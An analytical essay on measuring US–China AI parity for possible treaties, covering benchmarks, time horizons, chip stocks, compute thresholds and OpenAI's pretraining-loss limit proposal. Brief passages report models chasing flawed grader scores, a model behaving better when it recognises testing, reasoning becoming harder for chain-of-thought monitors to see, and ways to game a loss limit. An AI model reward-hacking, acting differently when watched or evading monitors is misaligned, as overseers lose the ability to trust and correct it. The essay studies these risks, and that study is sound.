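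Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published four months earlier, partly answers this question. It fitted several curves to the early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures, but the fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI conceded that the first three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. The results are good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but they do not show that one point on the index always represents the same improvement.

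Lewis is probably right that the scores do not have equal units. One reader of the post replied that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees. But rivals can still compare their strength by the lag in months, which does not require equal units. An analyst finds this lag by looking up when American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change that date as long as the order of the models stays the same. Lewis's argument therefore weakens a claim like "3% behind" more than one like "seven months behind".

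Measuring the lag in months also has a weakness, because it leaves out how much a month of progress matters. A seven-month lead could mean a slightly better chatbot, or it could mean having a model that can break into a power grid when the rival's cannot. The post *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly, without combining them into one number. Lewis likewise advises replacing the general question with specific ones. This is sensible for two governments worried about attack, because deterrence depends on what each can do to the other.

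### Time horizons

Another approach is to measure models in units that people already understand. The research organisation METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has people with relevant skills carry out a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each takes. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve:

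chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the capability formula again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of four hours, α is 1, and each unit on the logarithmic scale is a doubling, it would complete about 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The calculation does not depend on how fast the model works.

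Horizons have grown quickly, doubling about every four months by scaling01's account. Lewis gives them as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Horizons are measured in human working time, and equal increases in minutes need not be equal increases in capability. If they were, Opus 4.6 would have brought a larger advance than the whole earlier history of computing. On a logarithmic scale, the step was about 1.3 doublings, which seems far more ordinary.

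The result also depends on which programmers are timed. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers on some tasks taken from METR's code, so a task that took its engineers two hours could take outsiders 20. If the United States and China each timed their own programmers, the same model could get two very different horizons. The two countries would have to agree on which programmers to time as well as which tasks to use.

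METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval, because few tasks in the test set were long enough to show where the model began to fail. If one rival's true horizon were 20 hours and the other's 100, both might appear as "at least 16", and the two governments could mistake a large gap for parity. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because timing one person on a one-month task takes a month of skilled work.

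Longer horizons also don't translate directly into useful work. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, METR first found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20%, then that it sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than a fivefold increase in horizon suggests.

### Uneven models and the choice of weights

AI models have jagged capability, meaning they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similarly difficult. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet Stanford HAI reports that the best model on a test of reading clock faces was right only about half the time, compared with 90% for people.

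Unevenness matters for parity because two models can each lead in different areas. Suppose countries A and B test their best models on cyber, biology and coding.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 90 | 70 |
| Biology | 50 | 80 |
| Coding | 70 | 65 |
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 71.7 |
| Average, cyber counted twice | 75 | 71.3 |

B leads if all the weights are equal, but A leads if cyber counts twice as much as each of the others. They tie when cyber counts 1.25 times as much, so a small change in the weights can change which country is ahead. The right weights depend on what each government fears or hopes to do, so the scores alone can't determine them.

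The Cold War had the same problem when the United States led in warheads and the Soviet Union in throw-weight. Each side may choose the weights that favour it. If A's generals expect cyber attacks to decide a war and B's expect biology to do so, both may believe they are stronger, which is the case Blainey considered dangerous. If each side instead chose weights out of fear, both would think they were behind, as the United States did during the missile gap.

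Kimi K3 had this kind of profile. According to scaling01, it led all other models at building attractive web pages and was among the best at writing efficient code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. This unevenness largely explains why its lag differed so much between the two indexes. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out several steps by itself. Epoch AI's index has no hand-picked weights, although the choice of tests still affects the result.

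The unevenness was greatest in cyber. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks, on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what a government or the developer could do with those models. Ordinary customers would be able to do less. A Chinese official who looked only at general rankings would have overestimated China's cyber capability, and an American official might have too.

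There is good evidence that jaggedness has limits. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. Epoch AI's formula, which gives each model a single capability number, accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, although some of that comes from differences between the tests. Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities lie behind the pattern. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found a single general factor, another that found two, and a third that found three. It attributes the disagreement partly to the studies' use of different sets of models.

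A strong general factor means that weights matter little when one country is far ahead. If B's scores in the example were all 20 points lower, B would lead only with biology weighted more than 6.5 times as heavily as each of the other subjects, which few people would defend. Near parity, however, the two countries have almost the same general ability, so most of the remaining difference is in their profiles. The general factor can show that American models in 2026 were far better than Chinese models in 2023. It is much less useful for deciding who leads when the two countries are a few months apart, which is when a treaty based on parity would depend on the answer.

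### Tests that models have already seen

A model can get a high score because its training data included the test questions. The score then partly reflects memorization. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid without deliberate effort because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers appear. If one country's developers removed test questions from their training data more carefully than the other's, their models would look weaker by comparison than they were.

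Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, by training it on similar ones. According to Stanford HAI, critics faulted the American company Meta in 2025 for using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to improve its rankings, and for possibly training on test data. Meta disputed this. Stanford HAI also discusses a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that training on more Arena data improved results on tests derived from the Arena. A high rating may therefore partly show that a developer has learned what Arena voters like.

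Singh and colleagues also worried that developers could test several variants privately. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, and the developer publishes only the highest. That rating will be about 15 points too high on average, and the lead behind the 2.7% figure was only 39 points.

A developer's choice of which tests to publish can also affect how large the gap appears. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or biology. Scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier in coding but that the results could not show it was better overall.

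Since the second half of 2025, leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, and tuning models to the test may explain part of this. Scaling01 suggests that the skills the index tests are easy to identify and train for, but also that following is easier than leading and that some Chinese models may have learned from American ones. Public scores cannot show how much each cause contributed. The cause matters to a rival because tuning a model to a test improves it little beyond that test, whereas real skills learned from another model carry over to other tasks.

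The usual protection is to keep the questions secret. Two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 were protected this way: a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built itself. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore harder to dismiss than a ranking from public tests alone. But Beijing has no reason to trust a secret American test, and CAISI cannot show Chinese officials the questions without giving Chinese developers a chance to train on them. If the two governments wrote a test together, each would know the questions and could pass them to its own companies.

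## Chips and training compute as the thing to count

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to missiles. Few companies can make them, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. A rival can count them without making them less useful, unlike test questions, which lose their value once both rivals know the answers. Two governments could agree to limit how many chips each country owns, or how much computing goes into any one model.

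### A common unit for different chips

Chips vary in power as much as missiles did, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, and 8-bit numbers are imprecise but often good enough for AI. An H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so a chip that can do half as many counts as 0.5 H100e.

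Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million, a ratio of about four to one. But the average Nvidia chip has the computing power of about 3.9 H100s, and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. The totals are therefore 23 million and 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 26 to one. Counting chips without converting them understates Nvidia's lead, much as counting launchers understates a country's warheads when each missile carries several.

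The conversion is based only on peak arithmetic speed, although chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. These delays matter most when a model is writing an answer, because the chips have to read its weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as half an H100 because it does about half as much arithmetic, but it reads memory about as fast, so it could come close to matching an H100 at generating answers. However, Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less performance out of each chip.

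In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute grew only 2.6-fold. Both figures are valid, but a country whose chips had fast memory and slow arithmetic would prefer to negotiate in H100e, which measures only rated compute and would make its stock look smaller.

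### How many chips each country has

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, or five to one, but it counted only supercomputers, so the two ratios do not show that China has fallen further behind.

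The Chinese total is much less certain than the American one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Smuggling is a large part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million. China's total was therefore about 1.9 million H100e, but the uncertainty about smuggling alone gives a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

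Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports allege went to China or disappeared, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, and reached a central estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by their likely sales, and gave 700,000. The estimates are close enough to be mildly reassuring, though both depend on guesses about trade that nobody has seen. Customs records add some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

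The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to only about 220,000 H100 equivalents, before Washington began to require a licence for the chip in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new compute, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

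Huawei cannot easily make up for the lost imports. It has depended on foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. China makes little of the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

American policy could change the ratio faster than Chinese factories can. The Trump administration decided to allow exports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20, provided they did not reduce supply to American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, has tried to make that condition precise. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100e, so such a sale would have more than doubled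 China's stock. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so the size of its arsenal did not depend on American export licenses. China therefore has good reason to distrust a balance that depends partly on its rival's permission, and to keep building its own chip industry even at great cost.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI has followed a large data centre that Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, since workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Its *Huawei Horinger* explains how analysts use satellite pictures to estimate the number of chips. They first check whether a building is finished and running. Coloured smears over the cooling fans show that the fans are turning, and water vapour above the towers or cars parked outside can provide further evidence. The analysts then use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers draw, since nearly all of it turns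 into heat. To convert power into a number of chips, they rely on company disclosures and other reports to learn which chips are inside and how many of the racks are full.

In August 2026, analysts using these methods estimated that the Horinger campus had about 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. They left out one part of the campus because it lacked the cooling that AI chips need. The first building took about 20 months from land clearing to operation, similar to the time needed for a Soviet missile complex around 1960, so a rival has time to notice a large site before it starts operating. Outsiders can check their totals against chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how to estimate these sales from earnings reports, company disclosures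 and press coverage.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. They can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building's cooling fans run in all three cases. Even a public announcement may not make this clear. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips in some of the training of its V4 model, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei did not specify which stage, so the chips could have done much of the pretraining or none of it.

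A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these chips out. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless compute providers have to identify their customers. Small sites are also hard to detect, because a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building and might use little more power than the buildings nearby.

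### Three things that "compute" can mean

The number of chips owned is a stock, like the number of missiles. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model, which depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they run and for how long. A third count covers everything else the chips do in a year, mainly research experiments and running finished models.

A limit on the compute used to train each model may have little effect on how many chips a company has or how much compute it uses in total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and used them about equally for research and development, including training, and for serving its users. If all these chips ran at 40% of their peak rate, they would carry out 10^26 operations in less than a day. A company of that size could obey a limit of 10^26 operations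 per model and still use hundreds of times as much compute each year to run experiments and serve customers.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act places requirements on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The American AI Diffusion Framework set export rules for models above 10^26, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the framework. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but don't forbid larger models. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before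 training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

A treaty limit would need stricter counting rules, because more would depend on the count. An H100 takes about twice as long to do a 16-bit operation as an 8-bit one, so a limit that counted both equally would let a developer do about twice as much work by choosing 16-bit operations. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count a small model trained on a large model's outputs. If the large model's training did not count, a developer could keep the small model under the limit while benefiting from a training run far above it.

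### How better methods wear away a limit

Even a perfectly obeyed limit on training compute would allow more capable models every year, because better algorithms keep increasing the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years, training with 10^26 operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^27 at the start. To hold capability constant, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 over the same two years.

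The lower limit would also be much harder to verify. The last column of the table shows how many H100s could reach that limit in 90 days, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate.

| Years after the agreement | What 10^26 operations buy, in starting-year operations | Limit that would hold capability still | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,700 |
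| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 450 |

At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 16,000 H100e would draw about 34 megawatts, and 450 would draw less than one. Inspectors would at first be looking for large industrial sites, and later for something the size of a shop. Epoch AI's smuggling report cites a Chinese dealer who described a single order of 2,000 chips, several times the two-year limit.

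The sixfold rate is uncertain, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall only to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, which about 1,800 H100s would take 90 days to reach. A cluster of that size would be easier to find, but it is still only about a fortieth the size of Horinger.

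Small secret projects may also gain less than average from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the total improvement to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

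If recent improvements follow the same pattern, a limit that fell sixfold a year would be stricter than intended and could fall more slowly. But both changes are several years old, and newer methods may behave differently. The pattern also doesn't help a limit fixed at 10^26, because runs of that size are large enough to get most of the benefit from such improvements.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

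Better methods had already weakened the threshold by December 2026. That month, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many had used considerably fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, provided nothing slowed its internal research. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had been asking since June for legal thresholds to be lowered to 10^25.

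The word "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26, and noted that it did not specify what kind of operations Anthropic had counted. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. It does not include the many experiments through which Anthropic learned to train these models with so little compute.

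backslashN called the news really bad for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to put them to dangerous use. If a frontier model needs less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner, and publishing the methods helps their owners. Another participant concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped.

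Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods found since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. That is about 32,000 H100s running for three months with 16-bit arithmetic, which would be difficult to hide. Nesov's figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound for now. If efficiency improves sixfold each year for another two years, the same job would need only about 900 chips. Inspectors enforcing an agreement could probably detect a secret attempt to match the best models of 2026 if it began soon, but would have much less chance by the end of 2028.

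### Why total stocks may still matter

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test new methods, produce artificial training data and carry out reinforcement learning. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* argues that better methods make limits on compute less effective, but that finding those methods also takes compute, so limiting total compute might slow their discovery.

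Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labour, a country with one-seventh of its rival's research compute would make progress about 42% as fast. The formula behind this estimate uses assumed exponents and leaves out what the slower country can learn from the faster one. It suggests that a large lead in chips brings a much smaller, but still substantial, lead in research speed.

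So far, China has trailed the United States by less in AI models than in compute. Worldwide sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If national stocks have grown at that rate, a seven-to-one American lead means that China has about as much compute now as the United States had two years ago. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months, probably in part because Chinese developers copy and learn from American models. American compute is also spread among many users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so if the Chinese government concentrated its chips in one project, it could compete with them at less than a seven-to-one disadvantage.

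Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, they would be far from equal when running millions of copies to search software for flaws or do scientific research. A limit on single training runs would not reduce this inequality.

Some proposals therefore count compute by its use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute and independent auditors to check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable and 19% on serving customers. They would cap the research share, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. Anthropic has already begun to publish how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements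 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Rival governments would find such reports harder to trust than satellite pictures, since chips can switch from serving customers to research without any visible change. However, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof devices that could certify what chips have done.

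Unlike a limit on single training runs, a ratio of total chip stocks keeps its meaning as methods improve, provided both countries use the same methods, because a sixfold gain in efficiency makes every chip on both sides more useful. But their methods may differ. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a country whose methods are one year ahead could match a rival with six times as many chips, and neither customs records nor satellite pictures would show that lead.

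## Pretraining loss as a common limit: the OpenAI proposal of November 2026

A measurement of the model itself reflects better methods as well as more chips. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies share one such measurement, pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text held out of its training, measured before reinforcement learning begins. Companies would agree on limits to this number and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models better. The agreement would bind companies rather than states, but like the nuclear treaties, it would need a rule for reducing very different systems to one number that rivals accept.

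### How to calculate the loss

Software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average of these values over all the tokens in the test is the loss, also called log-perplexity.

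Suppose two models take a test of four tokens:

| Token | Probability from model A | Loss | Probability from model B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.22 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average | | 1.15 | | 0.80 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is about 3.2 for A and 2.2 for B. A perplexity of 3.2 means that A's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens. Giving the correct token a very low probability adds heavily to the loss, and the fourth token alone accounts for half of A's total.

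Pachocki argues that learning to predict text produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly harness it. To predict the next line of a program well, for example, it helps to work out what the program does. According to 凤凰网, he also sees practical advantages in pretraining loss: it covers a broad range of abilities in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry risks of its own.

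### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November.

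Pachocki expects important new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 almost two and a half years. The range includes 0.693, where perplexity is 2, though nobody has shown that anything special happens there.

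The proposal is still an outline. In its main paragraph, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki asks for an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's auditing methods to become less effective as the loss falls. Several OpenAI employees quickly added that the company was not making a specific proposal.

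Part of the sudden acceleration may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. But OpenAI also changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and objects that newer models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Some of the sevenfold change is probably real, because it is so large, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

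### Anthropic's curve and the problem of units

On 4 December, Kaplan called the disclosure a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's curve in return. According to 凤凰网, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, has a loss of 0.237, and the company's strongest internal model reached 0.225 in November 2026.

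These figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. If they were on OpenAI's scale, even Claude 1 would be far beyond the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. The shapes differ too, since the decline in Anthropic's loss sped up much less than the decline in OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to February 2025 and by about 0.031 a year from then until November 2026.

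Tokenizers are one reason the units differ. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 25%. If the word is a single token, its loss is 1.39. If another tokenizer splits the word in two, and the model gives each half a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 per token. The prediction is equally good, but the loss per token is half as large. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would constrain Anthropic sooner. If a tokenizer produced 20% more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.84 per token would become 0.70.

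Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. Formatting is harder to correct for, because a model predicts text less well when its layout differs from the training data. The choice of text may matter less than Ord feared. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of results correlated strongly after adjustment for tokenizers.

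### Different abilities at the same loss

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. His evidence includes OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. 凤凰网 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's scale | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
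| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A rival worried about attack needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

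Loss can also improve without a matching gain in capability. 凤凰网 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the rise in capability index scores has not sped up nearly as much. A given fall in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

Ivanov's data give a rough estimate of how much a limit would slow progress. Among the 19 models, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a range of 35% to 75%. At these rates, a two-year limit would allow a gain of about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could easily be smaller, because these developers were also free to improve pretraining, whereas under a limit they would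 put more staff and chips into later training. It is also unclear whether results from open-weight models apply to the leading American ones.

### Making the number worse on purpose

Under a loss limit, developers would want their models to have a higher loss, which is easy to achieve. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss would be infinite.

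Smaller changes would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68, and its developer trains it to assign a probability of one in 10,000 to 1% of tokens that would otherwise have a typical loss. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 9.2, and the average rises to about 0.77. Judged by its loss, a model inside Pachocki's range would look slightly weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

A developer may not even need to sabotage anything. Kaplan lists ordinary training choices that would raise the loss without harming the model's performance after reinforcement learning. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and could change how they do this. They could add a second training goal beside next-token prediction, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once. They could also fail to fix a mismatch between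 the format of the test and that of the training data. None of this would lose them customers, because customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss.

In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim thought it harder to game than most plausible measures, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. They admit that the auditors might not know what counts as gaming. For example, a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once could be avoiding the limit or using a better method. START I's negotiators faced a similar problem when they counted a rehearsed warhead release as a warhead, but they were dealing with a known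 type of machine, whereas an agreement on loss would have to anticipate training methods that do not exist yet.

### Where the effort would go

Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller pretrained models with very intense reinforcement learning. They might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where it would not count towards the limit. The SALT I limit on launchers similarly moved competition towards accuracy and submarine tracking.

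He also thinks this kind of training could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of graded tasks in reinforcement learning, and a flaw in one grader can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody intended. Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores on an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, improved with the size of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

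Four models from one company are thin evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. Pachocki instead worries that lower loss makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this risk but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, and neither company has shown which danger is greater.

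A limit also creates an overhang, unused capacity that builds up under the limit and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, one year of such progress would equal about seven years at the earlier pace. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. If he is right, the overhang could be even larger.

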